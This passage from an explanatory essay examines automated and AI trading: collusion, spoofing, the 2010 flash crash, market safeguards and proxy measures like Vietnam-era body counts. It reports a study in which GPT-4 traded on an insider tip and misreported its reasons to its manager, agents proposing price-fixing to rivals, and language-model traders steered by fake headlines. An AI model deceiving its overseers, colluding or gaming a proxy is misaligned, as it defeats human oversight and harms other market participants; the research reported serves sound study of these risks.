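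The distinction does affect how long the profits would last. A firm with a better learning method could take advantage of overcautious rivals. Dou and colleagues doubt that it would, since the rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems to overestimate the firms' self-restraint. Trading firms have spent heavily to get ahead of one another by milliseconds, although their rivals could buy the same speed.

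Neither experiment shows that programs in real markets behave like this. In Dou and colleagues' experiment, the programs took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, and both used the same algorithm with the same settings. The second condition could hold in practice if firms rely on similar models. Aldridge adds that a market can produce good prices from naive traders as long as their errors are independent, but that learning agents with similar training data may make the same errors. In slides published by the European Central Bank, Goldstein describes follow-up simulations in which programs that plan ahead learned to push a price up together and then sell together, creating a bubble followed by something like a crash.

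People have also done harm using only permitted orders. In *spoofing*, a trader creates a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders that he intends to cancel. Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader, used a program to do this in futures markets in 2011. The program placed a small sell order, then several large buy orders at rising prices. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand and filled the small order, and the program cancelled the large ones. A court later sentenced Coscia to three years in prison. JPMorgan Chase agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing that went on for about eight years.

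Spoofing needs only two messages from the list, "enter order" and "cancel order". An exchange has no reason to reject either, since honest traders cancel orders all the time. American law defines the offence by the trader's intention to cancel, which the messages don't record. A learning program might arrive at the same pattern because it is profitable, without anyone at the firm planning it, and it is unclear whose intention a court would then examine.

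A narrow action space limits the kinds of harm a system can cause. The programs in these experiments could make trading more expensive, but they could not blackmail anybody. Restricting individual moves does much less to limit the kinds of harm that remain possible, because punishment and spoofing are patterns made of many permitted moves.

### Agents that can read and write

A language model can trade using the same buy and sell orders as any other program, but it can also read ordinary text and, if its owner allows it, write its own.

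*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, a 2023 paper by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, describes a test of what a trading program would do with an illegal tip. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, managed a portfolio for an invented firm. It received simulated messages saying that the firm was doing badly and that GPT-4 needed to produce better results. Then it received a tip about an unannounced merger. Although it had been told that management disapproved of trading on inside information, it often bought the shares anyway, and when it reported to its manager it usually gave some other reason for the purchase.

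GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers designed the scenario to put it under pressure, so the result does not show how often current systems would do this. Researchers at Apollo later used the same scenario to test whether they could detect deception from the internal activity of a different model, Llama 3.3.

The experiment also shows the difference between the two kinds of limit. No exchange would have rejected the order, because an order based on stolen information looks like any other. Management's disapproval was supposed to act as an internal limit, but it failed. The system deceived its manager in a report, a channel that conventional trading programs don't have. This is a problem for human oversight, which depends on such reports when people supervise a system without approving each action.

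Agents that can write to their competitors can propose cooperation directly instead of discovering it through hundreds of thousands of rounds of pricing. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, several language-model agents run competing vending machines in the same place and can email one another. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had emailed its competitors to propose common prices, and that they had gone along with it. This is an observation from a game, so it doesn't establish how often agents would do this. An explicit offer to fix prices is quick to make, and it leaves evidence that an investigator can read, unlike the tables of a Q-learning program.

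A system that reads text is also easier to mislead. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested three language models as traders and found that each sold its entire position after a single fake headline. The models did the same when shown a fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. When Wang and Saxena then simulated a market of 400 agents that made decisions in the same way, one fake headline crashed the market in every run.

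The simulated market could also fail without an attacker. During a fall comparable to the flash crash of 2010, 400 agents that sold as prices dropped deepened the decline from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. In the main runs, each agent sold everything in one order, and all did so within the same decision cycle. Real agents with different models, instructions and timing would probably be less synchronised, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Automatic halts and firm loss limits removed both effects, provided they operated outside the model.

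The agents in these simulations still only bought and sold, but they took in a wider range of inputs. A spoofer can fool an HFT program that reads only numbers from the exchange, but has to risk money to place the false orders. Anyone who can get a false story in front of a program that reads the news can fool it. The definition of a bounded system covers tasks, actions and time but not inputs, so a system can meet it fully and still be easy for an outsider to steer.

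Some designs also allow actions beyond trading. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic schemes for language-model trading agents, seven of which had public code. Two of the seven run code written by the model directly on the host computer, without a *sandbox*, an isolated area that keeps a program away from everything else. Their task is still trading, but these agents can do much of what that computer can do. None of the seven releases includes the part that would send real orders, so they are research prototypes. Live products also exist. Robinhood, an American brokerage, had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026.

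Human traders have already made large profits by acting outside the order book. In 2015 the SEC charged 32 people and companies over a scheme in which hackers broke into newswire services, which hold companies' announcements until their release. The hackers passed earnings reports to traders, who traded on them before they were published. The SEC put the illegal profits at more than $100 million.

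Competitors who had not read those reports could not have made up for it with better pricing or speed. The traders who had them placed ordinary orders that any exchange would accept, and their decisive advantage came from stealing the reports from another company's computers. An autonomous agent that pursued profit by any available means would have an advantage here over a program that can only trade. The main obstacle to such an agent is criminal law, which works by making people fear punishment. A firm would still be legally responsible if its agent stole such a report, so its managers have a strong reason to decide for themselves what the agent may connect to.

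## Profit and loss as a score

Whatever a trading program does with its short list of messages, the result is a profit or loss that the firm can calculate every evening.

### Marking to market

*Marking to market* means valuing whatever a firm still holds at the current market price. Suppose a program buys 1,000 shares at $10.00 in the morning and sells 600 of them at $10.04 during the day. It keeps the other 400 overnight, and the last price of the day is $9.98.

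| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid for 1,000 shares | −$10,000 |
| Received for 600 shares | +$6,024 |
| Value of 400 shares at the close | +$3,992 |
| Result for the day | +$16 |

The next morning the program sells the 400 shares at $10.01, which is 3 cents above the value in the firm's books, so the second day's result is $12. The two results add up to $28, the cash the program made. Marking to market splits this total by day without changing it, so the firm can measure results before the program has sold everything.

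Profit and loss measures very different strategies in a common unit. One program may trade Swedish shares and another American futures, but at the end of each day the firm can compare their results in dollars, and the next day it can move money from the worse to the better.

This works because other people trade the same thing at a published price, so the program's owner can't choose the number. Without such a price, or where accounting rules let a firm ignore it, losses can stay hidden. Silicon Valley Bank valued government bonds at their historical price rather than their current one. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) traces the bank's 2023 failure to this practice.

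### How quickly skill becomes visible

A program may make money through luck. Investors commonly use the *Sharpe ratio* to separate luck from skill. O'Connor's *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* defines it as an investment's average return above the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. The standard deviation measures how much results typically differ from their average.

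Ignoring the return on cash, a program that makes $1,000 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $2,000, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Over *N* days the expected profit grows in proportion to *N*, but good and bad days partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows only with √*N*. A year has about 252 trading days, so the annual ratio is 0.5 × √252, or about 8.

The *t*-statistic measures how many standard errors an average lies from zero. As Gundersen (2022), in *The Sharpe Ratio*, shows, it is the same ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of observations. For an annual ratio *S* and *Y* years of trading, this gives

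*t* ≈ *S* × √*Y*, so *t* reaches 2 after about (2/*S*)² years.

Statisticians often use a t-statistic of 2 as a threshold because a program with no skill would reach it by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. A program with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which would be unremarkable for an ordinary investment fund, takes 16 years to reach that threshold, while one with a ratio of 8 takes about 16 trading days.

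Some HFT firms do have ratios this high. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) found an average of 9.2 among 31 firms trading one American share-index future over a month. A later draft covering two years, *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (2014), found a median of 4.3. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) covered 16 HFT firms trading 25 large Swedish stocks over five years. The median firm's ratio was 1.61, but the firm at the 90th percentile reached 11.1.

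| Annual Sharpe ratio | Trading needed for *t* to reach 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1.61 (median, Swedish stocks) | about 18 months |
| 4.3 (median, American future) | about 55 trading days |
| 8 | about 16 trading days |
| 11.1 (90th percentile, Swedish stocks) | about 8 trading days |

So the figure of 16 days describes a very good firm, and the typical firm in Sweden would need a year and a half.

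A ratio of 8 does not require much skill on any single trade. Suppose a program makes 625 independent trades a day, or 10,000 in 16 days, and each trade has a 51 per cent chance of winning $1 and otherwise loses $1. Its average daily profit is $12.50 with a standard deviation of about $25, which again makes a daily ratio of 0.5.

A planner at a ministry who repeatedly chooses between two courses of action might be right 60 per cent of the time, where a coin would be right half the time. After *n* decisions, the planner can expect to be 0.1*n* correct choices ahead of the coin, whose score has a standard deviation of √*n*/2. The lead equals two standard deviations when 0.1*n* = √*n*, at *n* = 100. The planner is a much better judge than the program and needs only a hundredth as many decisions to show it, but making 100 decisions takes 25 years at four a year.

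### What the arithmetic assumes

Both calculations give the point at which the expected lead reaches the threshold. Actual results vary, so a program with a true ratio of 8 has an even chance of passing the threshold of 2 by day 16. To have an 84 per cent chance, it needs about 35 days, while a fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs 36 years.

The trading calculation also assumes that daily results are independent, that the program's skill and the market stay the same, and that no rare, enormous gain or loss dominates the average. In practice, calm and turbulent days cluster. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this clustering changes the margin of error.

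The planner's calculation depends on more conditions. The decisions must be independent and about equally difficult, a coin flip must be right half the time, and someone must be able to tell afterwards whether each choice was correct. The last condition often fails in war and politics, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other plan.

Professional investors make mistakes with these figures too. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists five, including failing to allow for the number of strategies tried. Suppose a computer generates 1,000 strategies, of which 10 are good, and each is put through a trial. If a good strategy has a 50 per cent chance of passing and a worthless one has a chance of just over 2 per cent, about 5 good strategies and 23 worthless ones will pass, so fewer than one in five of those that pass will be good.

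Software that can easily propose strategies makes this problem worse, but a firm with fast feedback can run the strategies that passed for another few weeks on new data, which would remove nearly all the worthless ones. A ministry that wanted to repeat the test on its planners would have to wait another 25 years.

### What plentiful feedback does for AI

Developers can use a daily score in dollars to train a system, then to test it on days left out of the training. They can also use it to measure the effect of a single change. The Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections in March 2011 and September 2012, and not every firm bought them. Baron and colleagues found that firms that moved up the speed ranking went on to trade more profitably than firms that fell behind.

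The firm also finds out quickly when a system fails. Suppose the program that used to make $1,000 a day starts losing $1,000 a day, with the same daily swings as before. After four days it is on average $8,000 behind where it should be. That is twice the $4,000 standard deviation of four days' results, so the firm already has good reason to withdraw it.

Jon Danielsson's *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets* explains that AI also suits a bank's own risk management and a regulator's checks on individual banks, because both have clear rules, precise objectives and outcomes that people can observe directly.

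Developers can sometimes get plentiful feedback without a market. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers can pool experience from a thousand cars and so gather it a thousand times as fast as from one. When a new kind of error appears, they can correct it once for the whole fleet and test the new version before releasing it. This works because the cars repeatedly encounter similar junctions. Running a thousand copies of a system for planning wars would not provide a thousand wars to learn from. The copies could fight simulated wars, but their scores would be reliable only to the extent that the simulation was accurate.

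Fast feedback makes bounded systems easier to build and trust, but it doesn't keep them bounded. A firm could use the same daily profit figure to train an agent that pursues money by any means.

### When the score misleads traders

A second program could look the same on ordinary days as the earlier program that makes $1,000 on an average day, but have a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of losing $2 million. Its true average would be a loss of about $1,000 a day. Yet it would have a 78 per cent chance of getting through a year without the big loss, and a 36 per cent chance of getting through four years. Until the loss came, its measured Sharpe ratio would be about 8.

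A trader can build such a strategy by selling other people insurance against a market crash. The premiums arrive steadily, but the losses on one bad day exceed all the premiums collected. Virtu, a large HFT firm, told investors that it had lost money on only one day out of 1,238. Thousands of small, balanced trades a day can produce a record like that without hiding the risk of a large loss, but a few years of selling insurance can produce one too. An investor can't tell which strategy was used from the count of winning days alone.

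Bailey and López de Prado devised a version of the Sharpe ratio that accounts for skewed returns and shows how much longer a track record must be when large losses are more common than large gains. The adjustment relies on past returns, so it can't account for large losses if the record contains none.

A record can also be accurate but out of date. The fastest firm in the Swedish study cut its reaction time from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Revenue depended on a firm's rank rather than its absolute speed, so a program that still reacted in 62 microseconds would have lost its lead without getting any worse. The problem is especially serious for slower strategies, because at a ratio of 0.5 the evidence takes 16 years to collect, and the market will have changed by then.

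Danielsson also uses a distinction that the economist Frank Knight made in 1921. *Risk* is what people can measure and express as probabilities, while *uncertainty* is what they know may matter but cannot quantify. If the stock market loses $200 billion in a day, the effect is small, because everyone knows that such falls happen. In 2008, potential losses of less than $200 billion on American subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) brought down the financial system. Banks had packaged those mortgages in a new way and guaranteed the packages, and nobody had earlier cases to show what would happen.

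He concluded that AI cannot reason about outcomes it has not seen. That now seems too strong a claim about AI systems in general, since a language model can read about past crises and discuss an unfamiliar one. But it is still very hard to tell whether its advice is good. According to figures that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, one country would take about 4,300 years to have 100 crises. Pooling all 38 members brings this down to a little over a century, but crises spread across borders, so many of the cases would be the same crisis.

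A financial institution's goal can change in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care mostly about survival on the remaining day. Governments' goals can also change in a severe crisis. They may suspend laws that stand in the way, and ministers, central bankers and others decide their goals as they go along. A system trained on the 999 ordinary days would learn to pursue profit, which is the wrong objective on the day that matters most.

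### Body counts and hamlet grades

Outside markets, people often have to use a *proxy measure*, something they can count in place of a goal they can't measure directly. Defenders of a computer network may count blocked attacks, and a political campaign may count clicks. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the goal. When careers start to depend on the proxy, people look for ways to improve it without advancing the goal.

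The best-known example comes from the Vietnam War. The war had no steady front line, and officials in Washington wanted evidence of progress. General William Westmoreland, who led the American forces in South Vietnam until 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition, aiming to kill communist soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the insurgents in the South, could replace them. The *body count*, the number of enemy dead that units reported, became a main measure of success.

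Officers knew that a high body count helped their careers, and their superiors could seldom check it. Officers could also easily report a dead farmer as a dead guerrilla. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 civilians might have died. Soldiers could therefore raise the score by killing people the war was supposed to protect. In a survey that the retired general Douglas Kinnard published in 1977, only 2 per cent of the American generals who replied considered the body count a valid measure of progress.

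Even an accurate count of enemy dead would have been a poor guide to progress in the war, because North Vietnam could limit its losses by avoiding battle and could send more men when it chose to. In 1967 American military intelligence and the CIA also disagreed about whether to count part-time village militias as enemy forces, so the estimated size of the force that attrition was meant to wear down depended on the answer.

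The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began the same year, was a more careful attempt. Each month, American advisers rated more than 12,000 hamlets on 18 indicators, half of them about security and half about development, such as schools and local government. A computer combined these ratings into a grade from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate letter for hamlets under Viet Cong control. According to the system, about two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure places at the end of 1967. A few weeks later, in the Tet Offensive, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities. The grades may have been roughly right about the hamlets, but they did not measure the communist forces' ability to organise such an attack.

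Advisers also had a reason to be generous, since a bad grade reflected on their own work. In 1970 the system's designers replaced the advisers' overall judgements with detailed factual questions, and a computer worked out the grade using weights that the advisers did not see. This made the score harder to manipulate, but commanders could still use it badly. The computer rounded its results, so two nearly identical hamlets could receive different grades, and the one with the lower grade was more likely to be bombed. In a 2018 study, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared such hamlets and found that bombing increased Viet Cong activity and weakened local government.

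Their work also shows that the system contained real information, since historians and economists still learn from it. But it failed as a measure of who was winning. By the early 1970s it rated more than 90 per cent of the population as relatively secure. Good village ratings did little to predict or prevent the regular North Vietnamese army's conquest of the South with tanks and artillery in 1975.

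A trader who exaggerates the value of his shares is found out when he tries to sell them, because buyers won't pay the inflated price. There was no similar check on exaggerated body counts. A system trained to maximise the body count would probably have found the same shortcut as the 9th Infantry Division sooner. It would also have been less likely to report the killing of civilians, as one of the division's soldiers did in an anonymous letter to Westmoreland in 1970.

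### Who chooses when nobody can keep score

If a government can't say in advance what would count as winning, it can't write that into a bounded system's task, and a fixed substitute may go wrong, as the body count did. This favours an autonomous agent that can work out what the government would want and change its methods when an indicator becomes misleading.

Drexler draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. He argues for leaving strategy to people partly because the criteria for judging it may be ambiguous. A system that prepares options for them doesn't need to combine each option's advantages and disadvantages into one number. It can use the *Pareto criterion*, which rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

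Suppose plan A would end a war in one year with 500 deaths, plan B in two years with 300, and plan C in two years with 600. The system can discard C, because A is better on both counts. It can't choose between A and B until someone decides how many more deaths are acceptable to end the war a year sooner, and people have most reason to keep that part of the decision for themselves.

Drexler also doubts that a bounded system needs a formally defined goal. Translation software works well even though nobody has formally defined a good translation. He would divide even a task as broad as cancer research into many smaller tasks and include human oversight in the work. In a war, a bounded system could estimate how many trucks a road can carry each day, even if the government has not decided what peace settlement it would accept. The difficulty of defining victory is therefore a weaker argument for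 autonomous agents than it first appears.

But people were in charge in Vietnam, and they chose the body count as the measure. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes controlling very capable AI through the kind of structure that human institutions already use, with authority, delegation, accountability and review. The American army had all of these, and it held officers accountable partly by their body counts. Such a structure protects the real goal only if someone who gains nothing from the measure can question and replace it.

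When an AI system prepares options for officials, developers can easily count how often officials accept its plans and use that count as a proxy for quality. A system trained on that number would learn to write plans that appeal to officials. Drexler is right that developers need not optimise advice for acceptance, but they would be tempted to, because better measures may take decades to produce a result.

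Slow feedback also weakens the competitive pressure to hand strategic choices to AI systems. A trading firm that has a person review every order can see the cost in that day's profit. A government that lets ministers set its war aims has no such figure, and a rival that gives the decision to an AI system cannot quickly show that it has gained anything. Even an advantage as large as the planner's could take 25 years to become visible. But a government that handed over these choices anyway could wait just as long to discover that the system was choosing badly.

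## Halts, cancelled trades and capped losses

A trading firm that sees a bad result in the evening can withdraw the program responsible, but some faults do their damage within minutes, and markets have separate safeguards for those. In the United States, many of these safeguards took their present form after the flash crash of May 2010.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, and all E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version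 of its summary.

Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were pulling back. Waiting orders to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. The regulators didn't name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed.

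The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

When a program sells in proportion to trading volume, its sales can set off trading that makes it sell more. If two HFT firms pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 10,000 contracts to the volume, so the program sells about 900 more, although no new buyer has appeared. Something like this seems to have happened on 6 May. HFT firms bought many of the program's first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the price fell by 3 per cent. In the 14 seconds after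 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. By then the waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many investors leave *stop orders*, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, if a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, the matching engine stops pairing orders for five seconds, though traders can still send, change and cancel them. The engine then holds an auction, as it does at the start of each day, and returns to continuous trading. According to CFTC testimony from the same month,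 the pause was meant to let new orders restore balance to the order book. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, while the price was rising.

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many trading firms' systems stop automatically after a large price move so that staff can check what is happening. Staff had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades later, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop orders from small investors. Some were filled at *stub quotes*, prices far from the market that dealers post only because they are required to quote something. A few shares traded at one cent, and others at $100,000.

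By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade that was 60 per cent or more away from the 2:40 price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

The CME's pause helped the futures market because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. In the stock market, trading firms paused one by one, which did harm because the market lost the firms that usually stand ready to buy while other people went on selling.

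### The dispute over causes

The regulators concluded that the sell program set off the crash and that its interaction with other programs made the crash worse. The CME objected, and the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) printed part of the CME's reply. The exchange considered the sales legitimate hedging and pointed out that they made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running.

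Net selling by investors who didn't plan to buy back within the day is a more useful measure here than volume, which counts a contract every time it changes hands. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors sold a little over 80,000 contracts net, of which the program accounted for 35,000, or about four in ten. Investors on the other side bought only about 50,000. But the program sold more contracts after the pause than before it, and the price rose. Its size therefore can't fully explain the fall, and the shortage of buyers must have mattered too.

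Many people blamed HFT firms. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every completed E-mini trade, with the account on each side, and picked out the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before it. The relationship between their buying and the price was also the same during the crash as on the earlier days. They had never had room to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, so they hadn't stopped doing a job they normally did. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available orders ahead of slower traders. The records contain only completed trades, so they can't show who cancelled waiting orders.

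Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point to the links between markets. Arbitrage firms normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, so a seller on one exchange can indirectly reach buyers on all the others. If these firms stop trading, the seller can reach only the buyers on that exchange. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

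Five years later, American prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house and had been spoofing the E-mini market that day with orders worth about $200 million. He pleaded guilty in 2016, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. He had used similar methods since 2009 without causing a crash, and some researchers think it highly unlikely that he caused this one.

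The price triggered the pause in E-mini trading, so no one had to know the cause of the crash first. The official report came five months later, and the criminal charges five years later. A safeguard that works without a diagnosis is especially useful when many programs interact too quickly for anyone to follow.

### How the safeguards work

Today's American safeguards begin before an order reaches the exchange. Since 2011, brokers have had to run *pre-trade checks* on their own and their clients' orders. These checks are separate from the trading program and compare each order with limits on size, price and total money at risk. With a limit of $1 million per order, they would reject an order for 100,000 shares at $25. If many orders look wrong, the firm can use a *kill switch*, which cancels its waiting orders and blocks new ones. Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012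 because faulty software sent millions of unintended orders and the firm had no automatic control that stopped them.

A check on trading is ineffective if its limits are set too high. Markets Media's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded a small fraction of that in a day. The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times in under two years, and the firm paid $12.5 million.

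The next safeguard is a *price band* for each stock. The band for a large company is usually 5 per cent on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and buyers haven't taken them all within 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes on every American exchange and then restarts with an auction. These bands, which prevent a $40 share from trading at one cent even briefly, replaced a simpler rule from June 2010 that paused a stock after a 10 per cent move in five minutes.

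Circuit breakers for the whole market depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13 per cent | All trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20 per cent | Trading ends for the day |

After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 per cent rule applies. On the day of the flash crash, the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which dropped by about 9 per cent. The lower threshold in force since 2013 would have halted trading that afternoon.

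If a bad trade gets through anyway, an exchange can cancel it, but this can leave a trading firm with a loss. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash, when they were normally worth $40, and sold them a minute later at $30 for a profit of $15,000. The exchange might cancel only the purchase, because it was more than 60 per cent below the normal price and the sale wasn't. The firm would then have sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own, and would lose $10,000 by having to buy them at $40. A firm that expects this will not buy in a crash, which is when the market most needs buyers. Trading firms told the regulators that they had worried about this on 6 May, and the exchanges then adopted clearer rules on which trades they would cancel.

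Traders in the E-mini can't see one another's names, but the exchange keeps an *audit trail* of which account sent each order, so investigators can find a manipulator years later. Sarao faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received one year of home detention because he had helped the government so much. He had shown investigators how to recognise cheating in the order book. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, the investigators reprogrammed their detection software as a result, and prosecutors went on to charge more than a dozen other people.

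*Margin* limits the damage that one trader's losses can do to others. Suppose a trader buys ten E-mini contracts at an index level of 1,100 and must deposit $5,000 on each, or $50,000 in all. The trader loses $500 for every point the index falls. If it falls by 40 points, the clearing house collects $20,000 from the trader's broker that day and pays it to those who gained. The broker asks the trader to restore the deposit, and sells the contracts if the trader doesn't. In that case the trader leaves with $30,000, and everyone else receives what they are owed. But if the index falls by 120 points before the broker can sell, the trader loses $60,000, which is $10,000 more than the deposit, and the broker has to cover the difference if the trader can't.

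### How well halts work

The effect of a halt is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same fall without one. The recovery in 2010 came immediately after the five-second pause, but this is a single case, and buyers might have returned then anyway.

On 24 August 2015, halts on individual securities seem to have added to the confusion. American share prices dropped sharply at the opening, but not enough to stop the whole market. The price bands then halted trading more than 1,200 times in about 470 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a collection of shares and trade like a single share. When the shares inside a fund stop trading, a dealer can't work out what the fund is worth or offset the risk of buying it, so halts in some securities removed buyers from others. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016)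 describes an adviser whose clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. Nearly a fifth of ETFs fell 20 per cent or more.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January the market closed for the day 29 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute halt, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. That gave them a reason to sell at once, even if they would otherwise have waited.

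Economists call this a *magnet effect*. In a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who fear a halt sell earlier, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds another reason. Optimistic investors often hold shares with borrowed money, and because they can't reduce their holdings while the market is closed, they do so beforehand. More pessimistic investors then set the price near the threshold. Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices clearly sped up towards the upper limit, but only weakly towards the lower one.

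The American breakers stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. All four halts came at the 7 per cent threshold. The market never fell far enough to reach the next threshold, 13 per cent, although it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. An industry working group later judged that the halts had worked as intended and found little sign of a magnet effect, but its members included the exchanges that run the breakers, so it wasn't neutral. The contrast with China still makes sense, because after the first halt the American market had to fall another 6 percentage points to trigger the second, which would also last only 15 minutes.

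Halts seem to work best when they are short, cover all linked markets, and leave a wide gap before the next one. This does not depend on how intelligent the trading programs are, but AI may make two other problems worse.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. When trouble starts, every institution must choose whether to stay in the market or get out, and those who sell first get the best prices. AI systems can choose almost immediately, and similar systems are likely to choose the same way. This prediction is based on incentives rather than measurement. If it is right, an automatic halt can still act in time, but it doesn't give a bank the cash to repay its depositors. Central bankers usually take hours or days to decide whether to provide that cash. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that authorities set up lending that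 starts automatically under certain conditions. People would still choose the conditions, and a system with limited powers would make the payments.

The other problem is a price that drifts slowly away from an asset's value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) puts language models into a classic experiment on bubbles. Twenty copies of one model trade one kind of share over 20 rounds. Each copy starts with four shares and 100 units of cash, which earns 5 per cent interest per round. A share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, or 0.7 on average, so it is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. This value stays the same throughout because the experimenters buy back all shares at a fixed price at the end. The agents know the rules.

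Averaged over all 14 models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later came down. It was typically about 10 units away from 14 with GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1, but stayed almost exactly at 14 with DeepSeek V3 or the newer Llama 3.3. Agents expected recent price rises to continue. Other things being equal, a 10 per cent rise in the last round added about 1.2 per cent to their forecast for the current round and about 6 per cent to their forecast for ten rounds later. During bubbles, agents often wrote in their plans that the share was overpriced and that they intended to sell it to someone else before the price fell.

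Most of the models that produced large bubbles are now old, and no people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large such bubbles would be in a real market. It does show that halts can miss a gradual rise. A price that climbs by 3 per cent a day is 81 per cent higher after 20 trading days, but it never moves far enough in one day to trigger a halt.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require instructions in the agents' prompts instead of relying only on circuit breakers. In their experiment, telling every agent to pay attention to the share's underlying value reduced the bubbles, and telling every agent to follow the trend enlarged them. But such an instruction is an internal limit, and a firm could profit by dropping its instruction while rivals kept theirs.

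### The conditions the safeguards depend on

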